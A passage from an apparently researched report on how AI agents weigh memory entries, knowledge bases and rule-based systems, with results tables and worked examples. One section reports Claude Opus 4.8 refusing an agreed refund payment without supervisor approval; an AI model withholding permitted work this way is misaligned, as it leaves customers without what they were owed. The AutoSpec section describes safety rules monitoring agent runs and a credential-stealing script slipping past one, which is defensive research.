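| Model | No rule | Rule C in writing | Rule A, video | Rule B, video | Rule C, video | All three, video |
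|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 25 | 18 | 18 | 28 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Without the rule, the models therefore succeeded between 2.7% and 8.1% of the time, and all six successes were coincidences. In a Minesweeper task, the rule was to open the safe cell closest to the upper-left corner. One model opened the first safe cell in reading order, which was the same cell on all three boards. In another task, the rule was to merge conflicting records by keeping the newer values. All three models did this without seeing the rule because the workspace contained a file of timestamps.

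If the rule had been in the context, each of these runs would have looked like a case of following it. Three of GLM-5.3-Flash's eight successes with the written rule could be coincidence.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that agents follow a rule more readily when it agrees with their habits. This may well be true, but their two examples are thin evidence for it. In the main one, the number puzzle 2048, models succeeded "far more often" with rules to maximise the score or the merged tiles, which are common aims of the game, than with a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. They give no figures for this comparison. The corner rule is also standard advice for human players, so models may have succeeded less often with it because it was harder to carry out, not because it went against their habits. In the other example, models had to label the difficulty of programming problems, and they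 followed rules based on the number of examples on the screen more often than a rule based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even.

A failed run doesn't show that the model followed a learned habit instead of the entry, either. Before acting, GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of multiple-choice questions about the computer rules correctly, but it completed only 57.7% of the matching runs. In many of the failures, it had the rule right and got something else wrong.

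### A curated table and a corrupted one

The weights also matter when two entries contradict each other, because the model has to choose between them. In *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics*, Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues (2026) had an agent look for faults in recordings from inside a car. The agent ran detection programs that needed thresholds. A knowledge file contained a curated table of them, and the agent's memory file contained a corrupted one. The agent had to pass the numbers to the programs, so the log showed which table it had used.

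| Instructions | Curated table only | Corrupted table only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention both files equally | 25 of 30 runs | 4 | 1 |
| Favour the knowledge file | 30 of 30 runs | 0 | 0 |
| Mention both equally, more reasoning | 17 of 30 runs | 2 | 11 |

Hildenbrand and colleagues call the instructions the decisive factor. All five runs that used the corrupted table were in the group with even-handed instructions, which would happen about 2.6% of the time if the wording made no difference. This supports their view, but the agent preferred the curated table even when the instructions were even-handed.

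It is also unclear which change in the wording mattered. The second version told the agent to consult the knowledge file for thresholds and mentioned the memory only in its last paragraph, so both the order and the emphasis changed. The researchers didn't test instructions that favoured the corrupted table. If the agent had used that table every time under such instructions, there would be much stronger evidence that the instructions determined its choice. The model may also have noticed that the corrupted numbers looked odd.

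More reasoning led the agent to use both tables more often, but its answers did not improve.

### Facts that no model could have learned

One way to rule out the weights as a source is to use facts that no model could know. Mishra and Mishra (2026) did this in *When Does Memory Help?* with MERIT, a benchmark that measures whether agents act on remembered facts when they call tools. In one session, for example, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer asks the agent to wait. In a later session, they change the amount. In the last session, the agent has to pay the latest amount without being told it again. A program checks that the amount is not available anywhere else.

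Without a memory, GPT-4.1 mini never succeeded on these tasks in the main tests, so its successes with a memory must have depended on it. But when a search-based memory delivered the latest value of a changed fact, the agent acted on that value in only 30 of 55 cases. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the program that searched the tool calls sometimes missed values written in a different format.

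The search often returned the old amount beside the new one, with nothing to show which was current. The model's weights contained no conflicting amount here. Given both amounts, the agent chose the wrong one, averaged the two or asked the user. Memories that overwrite old values avoid this conflict. Across three models and three kinds of work, agents succeeded on 70–100% of tasks with changed facts when the memory overwrote old values in a list of facts, and on 80–100% when a model rewrote a summary after each session, compared with 30–95% when the memory was search-based.

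Claude Opus 4.8 had a different reason for not acting. In a small customer support test, it completed 75% of these tasks with complete transcripts of the earlier sessions in its context, while the three models in the main study completed all of them. When it did not act, it quoted the right amount but refused to pay it without a supervisor's approval, because the record of the change "traces back only to my own confirmation messages". The weights did override the entry in this case, but through learned caution rather than a conflicting fact. A real shop might want this caution, since a customer who keeps renegotiating a refund over several chats may be a fraudster.

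*When Context Misleads* (2026) proposes training models to make such judgements about authority. The model is given examples of a rule and wording that shows whether the rule is in force or is only private, hypothetical or not yet in use. It must then answer according to the rule that applies.

### Too much influence and too little

Both errors can occur in a single reply. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCalib*, gave models memories made up of several statements and assigned each statement a proper level of influence: 0 if the model should ignore it, 1 if it should give limited support, and 2 if it should determine a main conclusion. A judge model then rated the actual influence of each statement on the reply. For each reply,

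over-use O = Σ max(actual − proper, 0)

under-use U = Σ max(proper − actual, 0)

and the score is ½ to the power O + U.

Suppose the lamp agent's memory contains the 30-day rule, which should determine the reply (2), and a note that the customer once chose a gift card, which is irrelevant (0). If the agent insists on paying by gift card because of the note (2) and gives the rule only a supporting role (1), then O = 2, U = 1 and the score is (½)³, or 0.125.

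GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the nine models, but it gave every statement its proper influence in only 28.4% of replies. It over-used at least one statement in 53.3% of replies and under-used at least one in 35.8%. Every model except Qwen3-8B, a small model, over-used memories more than it under-used them.

The 28.4% figure is probably too low, because one misjudged statement is enough to fail a reply. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 96.7% of a sample of ratings. At that rate, if a memory had ten statements and the judge's errors were independent, the judge would pass only about 71% of perfect replies. The judge also rates the reply's text without removing any statements from the memory, so it can attribute to a memory something the model already knew.

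Cao and colleagues found that two common training methods reduced one of the errors but increased the other. They got better results with a method that removes statements from the memory, measures how the probability of each word in the reply changes, and directs the reward or penalty to the affected words.

*Delivered, Not Used* points out that MERIT depends on known fact values and MemCalib on target levels that someone has to set in advance. A shop can't apply either directly to its ordinary conversations.

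### Models that look facts up

Another approach is to keep facts out of the weights from the start, so that there is less for an entry to contradict. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them. Later papers call these "limited memory" language models. The method has four steps:

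1. GPT-4o marks the facts in 1,000 documents, each as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769".
2. A smaller model learns from these examples and marks the facts in the whole training text, which is about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The resulting 54.6 million facts form the database.
3. A new model trains on the text with the lookups written into it.
4. When the finished model writes a lookup, a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value, and the model continues from there.

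The important change is in step 3, where the loss that training reduces leaves out the values:

loss = −Σ log p(token | earlier text), summed over all tokens except the looked-up values

Training rewards the model for writing the right lookup but not for predicting "15 August 1769", so it does little to make the model store the date.

The researchers switched the database off to see what remained in the weights. The table gives results for models with 382 million parameters. The first measure is the share of facts in biographies the model wrote that a trusted source supports, with a penalty for short answers. The second is how often the model supplied the missing word in a statement within the first five words of its answer.

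| Training | Facts in biographies | Missing words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| With lookups, database on | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| With lookups, database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues emphasise how much the scores drop when the database is off, but the comparison with ordinary training is less impressive. On biographies, the model scored only 1.2 points below an ordinary model, so either it had memorised nearly as much or both models got most of their score from safe guesses. The 13.5-point gap on missing words is better evidence that the training kept facts out of the weights. The remaining 38.5% must also include some guesses, such as "actor" for the profession of someone in the film industry.

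Deleting facts worked well. In a test using questions about 200 fictional authors, the researchers removed the database entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never seen those facts, and its other abilities did not suffer. The strongest rival method, which changes the model's weights, made it somewhat worse at other things. The researchers expect edits to be just as simple, but this experiment only covers deletion.

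Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, looked more closely for deleted facts. They asked each question with the database intact, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and the search switched off. In 12,228 tests with the search off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time, or about 13 times. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 38.5% above, because the audit used different questions and required the whole answer to match.

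The model gave the deleted answer more often with the search on, in 0.7% of tests on the original database and in 13.6% on one that the researchers had filled with near-duplicates. For example, after someone deletes the entry for the capital of the United States, another entry may still give Washington, D.C. as the seat of its government. With that second database intact, the model had answered only about 33% of the questions correctly, so its success rate after deletion was still about two-fifths of the original rate. Almost all of the surviving answers came from the database, where a person can find the remaining entries and delete them.

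A model with this design should be less likely to ignore a correct entry, but it is probably also worse at recognising a false one, because it has fewer facts of its own to compare with the entry. None of these experiments tested this by putting false values in the database.

A newer version, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is more accurate, but it searches with a list of numbers taken from the model's internal state instead of a written query. With only 360 million parameters, it matched GPT-4o mini and beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a test of short factual questions. A person can't read the numeric query but can still see which entry supplied an answer, because the stored values are plain text with links to their source documents.

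## What changes when a program, not the model, applies the rules?

When ordinary code applies the rules, a log can show for certain which rule fired and on what facts. But the facts may be wrong, the rule may differ from the policy it is meant to implement, and the log can't show why anyone should follow the rule. Researchers learned much of this long before language models from MYCIN, a program that a Stanford team developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics.

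### How MYCIN answered "why?"

MYCIN's knowledge base contained rules such as Rule 009, under which a negative Gram stain and a round shape are strong evidence (0.8 on a scale that ends at 1) that an organism is *Neisseria*. A separate program, the interpreter, worked backwards from a goal. To identify the organism causing an infection, it collected every rule that could help identify it and checked their conditions one by one. An unknown condition became a new goal with its own rules, and if necessary the interpreter prompted the doctor for the answer.

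The interpreter recorded each goal, the rules it tried, and the condition on which a rule failed. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe two commands for exploring this record. WHY led from a question up to the goal it served, and HOW led from a conclusion down to the rules or answers behind it. The developers built all the rules from about 60 standard parts, each with an English template, so the program could print any rule in English. The explanation came from the same stored rule as the decision, which isn't guaranteed when an agent reports on itself.

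Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* includes a consultation in which question 23 was whether the patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. Instead of answering, the doctor typed WHY three times.

| WHY | Goal that MYCIN named | Rule that it printed |
|---|---|---|
| First | Is the patient immunosuppressed? | 343: a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed |
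| Second | Has the patient received corticosteroids? | 395: a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids |
| Third | Which organisms are causing the infection? | 543: in bacterial meningitis with only circumstantial evidence, corticosteroids point to *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* |

The doctor then answered no. Rule 343 ruled out immunosuppression, Rule 395 ruled out corticosteroids, and Rule 543 failed on its fourth condition. After the consultation, the doctor could ask whether MYCIN had considered steroids and follow the answer from Rule 543 through Rule 395 back to question 23.

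This is close to an ideal attribution. The record shows which rules the program selected and used. The interpreter always gives the same result for the same rules and answers, so a single rerun without Rule 543 would show what difference that rule makes.

The record also shows that MYCIN never asked about steroids. It inferred their absence, with certainty, from the answer to a broader question. If the doctor had forgotten about a prescription when answering question 23, the conclusion would have been wrong even though the interpreter had applied every rule correctly.

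### Reasons that nobody stored

Clancey found the limits of these explanations when he built GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students with MYCIN's rules. In MYCIN, WHY could only mean "which rule needs this information, and what does that rule conclude?" A student also needs to know why the rule is true and why the program asks about one thing before another, neither of which MYCIN could explain.

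Clancey's main example is a one-line rule: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but neither fact was in the knowledge base. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that in 1975 he knew what all the words in the rule meant but could not see why it was correct.

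The missing reason matters most in unusual cases. If an infection might kill a child and tetracycline could cure it, a doctor who knows that the danger is stained teeth can break the rule. MYCIN had no basis for making that exception, because its rule would have been the same if the drug were deadly to children.

The order of the questions had two sources. One was the order of the conditions within a rule, which the rule's author chose, often for a good reason. Rule 535, about alcoholism and meningitis, first checks that the patient is over 17. This check stops the program from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic, but a reader could easily mistake it for a medical claim about meningitis in adults.

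The other source was the order of the rules, which MYCIN tried by number. It could ask about alcoholism before steroids simply because someone had entered Rule 535 before Rule 543, and a doctor might have mistaken that order for a diagnostic strategy.

Even the numbers were hard to interpret. Clancey explains that a number like the 0.4 for *E. coli* reflected both how probable the organism was and how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment. An organism that was dangerous to miss might get a higher number than its frequency justified.

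The rule authors could not always have supplied the missing reasons. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. He and his colleagues later reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into another system, NEOMYCIN, which stored the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts. They spent many hours consulting the original rule authors to work out what the rules and conditions were for.

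By 1993 Clancey had also stopped thinking of a justification as an objective account of why a rule is correct. He now preferred to call it a design rationale, which should record what went wrong when the previous version of the rule was used. This is easier to write down than a full causal explanation, and a later editor can see from it what might go wrong if they change the rule back.

### Letting a model supply the facts

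MYCIN needed a doctor to type in every fact. A language model can instead read the facts from a letter or a chat, and ordinary code can then apply the rules. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, tested a system of this kind:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 translates the written policy into a logic program once, and lists the facts that the program needs.
2. For each question, a model fills in that list. It does not see the policy.
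3. Code converts the facts into logical statements.
4. A solver, which is an ordinary program, works out every answer that is consistent with the rules and the facts.
5. Code turns the result into a decision, such as a fee in dollars.

The logic program allows defaults, such as "a bag costs $100 unless another rule makes it free". This is useful because policies often state a general rule first and the exceptions later.

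At the lamp shop, the code would count the days since delivery. The agent could then count from the order date only if the model copied the wrong date into the list.

Nair and colleagues tested the system on airline baggage fees, income tax, rules for NBA basketball contracts, and messages that might violate a workplace policy. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with the policy in the model's prompt and then with the logic program.

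| Model | Airline fees | Income tax | NBA contracts | Workplace messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 → 100 | 7 → 31 | 25 → 48 | 95 → 96 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 1 → 94 | 2 → 31 | 39 → 50 | 96 → 94 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 1 → 97 | 0 → 31 | 27 → 49 | 96 → 97 |
| Granite-4.1 8B | 1 → 61 | 0 → 31 | 32 → 36 | 96 → 93 |

The system also handled rewording well. When the researchers made the airline questions wordier, angrier or more distracting, GPT-OSS still got 98% right with the logic program but only 27% with the policy in its prompt.

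The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of having a program apply the rules. A strong model wrote the logic program, while the weaker models had to interpret the whole policy themselves. The models that worked from a prompt also gave short answers, averaging 63 tokens for baggage fees and 28 for tax, so they could write out little arithmetic. GPT-OSS may have done hidden reasoning that isn't included in this count.

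Nair and colleagues also compare their system with models that turn policies into ordinary code. Their figures for that approach come from other papers, which used different models, and range from 0 to 44% on the airline questions. The logic program did much better, but nobody has tested both methods on the same models.

In the tax results, all four models scored 31% overall, with identical scores at each of the three levels of difficulty (58%, 28% and 7%). Models of such different sizes are unlikely to make the same number of reading mistakes, so most of the remaining errors must come from something they shared, probably gaps in the translated rules or in the list of facts. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of the translations.

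The logic program brought no clear benefit on workplace messages. The rules are simple, such as not working under the influence of alcohol. The hard part is judging what a message means, and the model still has to do that when it fills in the facts. One message reminded staff that vaping before meetings violates company policy. Granite treated it as a case of substance use, and the system marked it unsafe.

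### One passenger, two bags

A made-up baggage policy shows how a wrong charge can get through. Suppose an airline has three rules:

- On international flights, each passenger may check one bag of up to 32 kg free.
- Every other bag costs $100, or $180 if it weighs more than 23 kg.
- On domestic flights, no bag is free.

A passenger flies from Wuhan to Portland with a 20 kg bag and a 28 kg bag. Without the free allowance, the bags would cost $100 + $180 = $280. The passenger pays $100 if the heavier bag is free and $180 if the lighter one is free. The policy doesn't specify which bag is free, so a solver would return both answers.

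This ambiguity is common in real policies. Nair and colleagues' solver found two or three valid answers for 94 of the 300 airline questions, depending on which bag counted as free. The researchers added an instruction to choose the cheapest answer. The airline may well intend this, but it is a policy decision that appears only in the code. With the same instruction, our passenger should pay $100.

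| Error | What the program charges | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model records the flight as domestic | $280 | A wrong fact, which anyone can compare with the ticket |
| The translated rule makes a bag free only up to 23 kg | $180 | Correct facts and a rule that fired properly |
| The lighter bag contains a dialysis machine, which the policy doesn't mention | $100 | Nothing unusual |

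The first error happened in the experiment when Granite recorded the route of a passenger from Wuhan to Portland as "U.S.", so the solver applied domestic fees and calculated $2,249 for the ticket and bags instead of $2,314. The model made the same mistake with flights from Toronto, Tokyo and Nagoya. In a tax case, it copied gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, which changed the result by $1,956. These errors are easy to fix once someone looks at the extracted facts, but the calculation does not reveal them.

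A translation error is more serious because it affects every passenger in the same position. Someone has to compare the program with the original policy to find it, and a log of individual cases doesn't help much. Some errors would also stay hidden for a long time. If the translation dropped the words "on international flights", our passenger would still pay the right amount, and only domestic passengers would get free bags by mistake.

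*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models translate long policies into structured rules. The system produced a rule for 55% of the relevant passages that people had marked in part of the EU's AI Act, and for 71–76% of those in three other documents. In a separate test with GPT-5 mini, it covered 94% of the passages. But the rules often differed in content from the ones people wrote, with an average similarity of only 0.39 out of 1 in that test.

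Datla and colleagues list the models' typical errors: dropping or softening qualifiers, losing exceptions within exceptions, applying rules to the wrong people, and blurring the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". A fluent translation can contain any of these errors, and the logic program will then apply them consistently.

The dialysis machine poses a different problem, because the facts, the translation and the arithmetic are all correct. A clerk might realise that the airline never meant to charge for medical equipment, or at least ask a supervisor. The model in Nair and colleagues' system only fills in a list of expected facts. If the list has no field for medical equipment, the model leaves the machine out, and the log doesn't show that the passenger mentioned it. Clancey's tetracycline example has the same problem, although a doctor using MYCIN could at least see the unusual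 patient.

A developer could reduce this risk by adding a field for anything relevant that doesn't fit elsewhere and sending any case that uses it to a person. But the model would have to decide what is relevant without knowing the policy, so it would probably miss some cases and flag too many others.

### One path, one price

A tourism company owned by a Chinese city uses a similar division of labour for real orders. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports on six months of the system's operation. Travel agents send orders for tickets, cable cars and boat trips, nearly always as screenshots of chat messages. The company has more than 1,000 active pricing policies.

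A model first turns each policy into a tree whose branches are conditions in plain language. Each path ends in exactly one price. Managers can read and edit the tree, and it has to pass automatic checks before anyone can use it. For each order, a model extracts the facts, code finds the trees that might apply, a model picks the path that fits, and code calculates the total.

The model therefore never writes a price, but it still interprets the rules. In the Policy-as-Logic system, a solver decides which conditions the facts satisfy, whereas here a model decides, because the conditions can be anything a manager writes. The model might pick the wrong path even when it has all the right facts, just as an agent can misapply a rule in its context.

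The researchers checked 2,598 prices and found no "fatal numeric errors", such as a wrong total or a price that appears in no policy. The system's design almost guarantees this result. The definition of a fatal error also excludes a real price taken from the wrong path, and the system picked the wrong unit price in 384 cases (14.8%).

Even that figure applies only to the easier orders. Of 3,842 screenshots, staff had to edit the list of services in 1,842, often because the travel agent had left something out or changed the plan. They switched to a different package in 108 more, and to a different policy in 107 of the rest. Zhang and colleagues also excluded orders with inconsistent dates or group sizes, which left 1,349, about a third of the total.

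They blame most of the wrong prices on badly read screenshots and missing evidence. For example, a group might qualify for a military discount, but the chat messages don't include an ID card. The price in the company's records then depends on something a clerk saw and never wrote down. No rule can account for that, whether a model or a program applies it.

The arrangement makes errors easy to locate. Staff can correct the facts, choose another package or policy, or pick another path, and the system records which of these they did. This gives the company a large set of errors labelled by source, without paying anyone to produce it. Even with staff making these corrections, the company reduced the team that handles orders from 15–20 people to three.

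### When several rules count at once

Some decisions depend on weighing several signs, none of which is decisive. A fake hotel review may be vague, gushing and oddly detailed about the lobby, but a genuine one may be too. *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to judge each sign separately, then combines the judgements with a simple statistical formula. The system classifies texts and is not an agent, but an agent could make decisions using the same method.

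It learns its rules from labelled examples:

1. A model reads 20 examples and proposes five rules in ordinary language.
2. For every rule and every training example, a model gives a verdict z: +1 if the rule points to one class, −1 if it points to the other, and 0 if it doesn't apply. The program discards rules that apply to less than 20% of the examples.
3. The program finds a weight β for each rule by logistic regression.
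4. The model sees the 20 examples with the largest errors and revises the rules or adds new ones. The program keeps ten rules at most, and repeats the process until the results stop improving.

For a new text x, the probability of the first class (y = 1) is

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(b + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + ... + β_m z_m)

where b is a constant and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability. The program chooses b and the weights to make the training labels as probable as possible, with a penalty

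λ(α Σ|β_j| + ½(1 − α) Σβ_j²)

for large weights. The numbers λ and α set the strength and the form of the penalty. The part with |β_j| pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to exactly zero.

One task is to predict which of two tweets people will share more. At one stage, the rules included a preference for an authentic personal voice, with a weight of 0.223, and a preference for clarity in news, with a weight of 0.178. Suppose only these two apply and b is zero. If both favour the second tweet, the sum is 0.401 and the probability that it wins is 60%. If the voice rule favours the second tweet and the clarity rule favours the first, the sum is 0.223 − 0.178 = 0.045 and the probability is 51%. The program picks the second tweet in both cases, but a person can see that the 51% decision was very close and that the voice rule decided it.

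Each rule contributes β_j z_j to the sum, so we can see what each contributed even when either of two rules would have been enough. Removing one entry at a time can't show this. However, the tracing stops at the model's verdicts, so nobody can see why the model judged that a tweet had a personal voice.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the model could do the weighing itself. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy in per cent. In the last column, the program combines the separate verdicts. In the three columns before it, the model decides in one go, with more and more of the learned material in its prompt.

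| Task | No rules | Rules | Rules and weights | Rules, weights and the program's answer | Program decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 53.9 | 65.7 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 70.9 |
| Signs of stress in posts | 64.7 | 77.5 | 77.9 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| More engaging headlines | 61.2 | 66.9 | 65.2 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| Highly cited papers | 62.5 | 60.4 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Text written by AI | 82.4 | 89.6 | 85.2 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
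| More widely shared tweets | 63.5 | 64.4 | 62.5 | 64.7 | 65.7 |

On average, the program was right 73.5% of the time, and the model, given the same rules, was right 70.8% of the time. Adding the weights to the prompt lowered the model's average to 68.6%. Even when given the program's answer, the model averaged only 71.7%, so it must have replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse.

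Two Qwen models showed much the same pattern. Across the three models and six tasks, applying the rules with a program beat putting them in the model's prompt in 16 of 18 comparisons and tied in one. Adding the weights to the prompt made the model worse in 12 comparisons and better in five.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models are good at proposing and judging rules but poor at combining them. The experiment doesn't fully isolate these abilities, because the program received a separate verdict on each rule, while the prompted model had to judge all the rules and weigh them at once. Testing whether the weighing is the problem would require giving the model the finished verdicts along with the weights.

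The weights show which rule matters more, but the probability they produce can be a poor guide to how far to trust the answer. In one printed set of rules for headlines, the only two active weights are 0.039 and 0.005. If the system picks each headline at least some of the time, weights this small keep its probability within about two percentage points of 50%, yet the program was right 67% of the time on this task.

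### Exactly one rule fires

A designer can make tracing even simpler by arranging the rules so that only one can apply at a time. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that play video games. These agents are not language models. Each has several small neural networks, one per skill, and a short list of rules that determines which network is in control at each moment.

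The conditions have to be disjoint. If A_i is the set of situations in which rule i applies, then A_i ∩ A_j must be empty for any two different rules. In the game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers, fights enemies and has to surface for air. A language model helped to write these rules from the game's manual:

1. If oxygen is low or the submarine has picked up all the divers, surface.
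2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is within reach, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

The word "otherwise" makes the conditions mutually exclusive, and the last rule covers every remaining situation, so exactly one rule always fires. It also makes each rule depend on the ones before it, so a person can't understand a rule on its own. For example, the full condition for rescuing a diver is that oxygen isn't low, some divers are still missing, no enemy is close and a diver is within reach.

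A log of which rule fired doesn't show whether that rule made a difference. Suppose an enemy is close and no diver is within reach. The second rule fires and the submarine fights. If someone deleted that rule, the fourth would fire and the submarine would fight anyway. The log would correctly record the rule that fired in both cases, but a developer who wanted the submarine to avoid enemies would have to change two rules.

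The list can be short because neural networks handle the difficult part, choosing individual movements. An earlier system that used rules for those movements needed 16 rules with 46 conditions for Seaquest, and checked about 24 conditions per decision, compared with about three for the new list. With the new list, a person can see why the submarine is fighting but not why it made a particular movement, such as turning left.

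Emunds and colleagues also tried a version in which several rules can apply at once. The rules then narrow the choice of skills, and a trained network picks from those that remain. With an enemy and a diver nearby, the agent might fight first or go straight for the diver. This version is more flexible, but the rules no longer fully explain the choice. In most comparisons, both versions did about as well as ordinary trained agents or better, so using readable rules reduced performance little, if at all, in these games.

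### Learning the rules from mistakes

All these systems need someone to write good rules, and safety rules are especially hard to get right. Blocking every file deletion stops a coding agent from doing ordinary work, but a rule that blocks only one dangerous command misses the others. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from expert-written rules and improves them using records of agents' runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

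The rules combine simple tests, such as "makes a network call" or "reads credentials", which are small pieces of ordinary code. A rule fires if its tests give the right results for one step of a run, and a run counts as unsafe if any rule fires. Each round of learning has four steps:

1. The program applies the current rules to all the runs and collects the mistakes.
2. A logic-learning tool searches for the simplest combination of tests that separates the unsafe runs the rules missed from the safe runs they blocked.
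3. The program uses those tests to propose changes: adding a condition or an exception, removing a condition, or adding a new rule.
4. It keeps the best change if the score improves.

In the paper's example, the first rule blocks every script that makes a network call. This wrongly blocks nine scripts that only download software packages, so the program adds an exception for package managers. It then finds a script that steals credentials without triggering the test for network calls, and adds a second rule for scripts that read credentials and contact an outside computer.

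The example has a flaw. In the missed script, those two things happen at different steps, but all the tests in a rule must succeed at the same step. The new rule would therefore catch the script only if one of the tests also covered earlier steps. Ma and colleagues note that tests can include such history, but someone has to write them that way, because the program can only combine the tests it has.

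The researchers measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe runs that the rules catch):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers used 191 runs of agents that execute code and 100 runs of simulated household robots. The program learned from 70% of the runs in each group, and the researchers tested the rules on the other 30%, which stood in for later tasks.

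| | F1 on initial tasks | F1 on later tasks | Precision on later tasks | Recall on later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 0.973 | 0.957 | 100% | 91.7% |
| Household robots | 0.889 | 0.842 | 80.0% | 88.9% |

The rules for code raised no false alarms on the "later" tasks but missed one unsafe run in 12. Ma and colleagues split the runs at random, so these tasks did not actually come later. The small drop in the scores shows that the program didn't merely memorise its examples, but not how well the rules would work with new tools or new kinds of attack, which are the main reason the paper gives for updating them.

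The paper's headline scores, 0.98 for code and 0.93 for robots, are weaker evidence. Ma and colleagues say they come from runs the program had not learned from. But the robot test includes all 52 unsafe runs in the collection, so the test runs must have overlapped with the runs used for learning.

AutoSpec partly answers Clancey's complaint about missing reasons. Each change to a rule comes from particular mistakes by the previous version, such as the nine blocked downloads. If the developers keep those cases with the rule, they have the kind of design rationale he recommended in 1993. A later editor can then look up the scripts that led to the exception for package managers. But downloading packages is sometimes unsafe, and the cases don't explain why it would be safe.

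Ma and colleagues also asked ten practitioners with more than a year's experience with machine-learning systems to compare the learned rules with a language model that classified the same runs. Each looked at four cases and rated both methods from 1 to 5.

| | AutoSpec's rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| Easy to improve | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Trusted for real use | 4.80 | 2.77 |

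The ten participants preferred the rules in 101 of 120 comparisons and rated the two methods equally in the other 19. The ratings differed most on how easy each method seemed to improve. Participants suggested exact changes to the rules, but doubted that rewording the model's instructions would fix one error without causing another.

These are opinions, though, and the participants formed them after seeing the correct label for each case. The researchers didn't ask them to predict what a rule would do in a new case, and didn't test whether the suggested changes worked. A rule such as "block network calls except by package managers" is easy to understand and edit, but an edit that fixes one case can let an attack through in another.

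## Can people correct an agent by editing its knowledge base?

People can often correct an agent by editing its knowledge base if an entry caused the error and the agent follows the new text. An edit is faster than retraining and easier to undo. It is harder to predict what else the edit will change, or to notice that an entry has gone out of date.

### The four steps of a repair

Suppose the lamp shop's developer has found, through repeated runs, that the warehouse note "hold all lamp refunds until the stock count" makes the agent refuse refunds. Before changing the note, the developer has to predict the effect. Deleting it should end the refusals, but the agent may also rely on it when customers ask why replacement lamps are late. After making the change, the developer checks that the refusals have stopped and that nothing else has broken.

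That last check takes many runs. If an edit lowers the agent's accuracy on some other kind of request from 95% to 85%, the developer needs about 140 runs with each version of the text to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The effort can be worthwhile even for a small edit, because one added sentence in Huang's data-science experiment fixed 12 results and broke 12 others.

Editing an entry in the knowledge base is faster than retraining the model, which takes data and computing time. Retraining also changes the model's weights, which can affect any answer it gives, whereas an edit affects only the calls that include that entry, starting with the next one. Restoring the old text also restores the old behaviour, as long as the model and the other entries haven't changed.

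Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, show how hard it can be to reverse a change to the weights. A small model trained itself on coding tasks it had invented, and became less safe even though the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below the original level. A developer who had kept the old weights could return to them, but would also lose the new coding skills.

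### Entries that outlive their reasons

An entry that is accurate when the agent writes it can mislead the agent later, even if nobody edits it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that publishes software. The agent checks a library, the model that the library uses, and the key that signs the model, and records that all three passed. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks for the library. The agent finds the entry "Library grouse v2 passed verification" and publishes the library without checking it again.

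The library should now fail, because an object v passes only if its own check stands and everything it rests on passes too:

pass(v) = own(v) and pass(u), for every u that v rests on

Someone reviewing the library entry would find nothing wrong with it. The news about the key doesn't mention the library, so a search for "grouse" would not find the news either.

In Wang and colleagues' remedy, Tether, the agent stores each verdict with a list of the exact version of each item it rests on. Before a later request, ordinary code follows these links through the whole store. If anything a verdict rests on has failed or has a newer version, the code shows the verdict to the agent as unsettled, and the agent usually checks again. Truth maintenance systems from the 1970s withdrew beliefs in the same way, but Tether has a language model extract the links from conversations.

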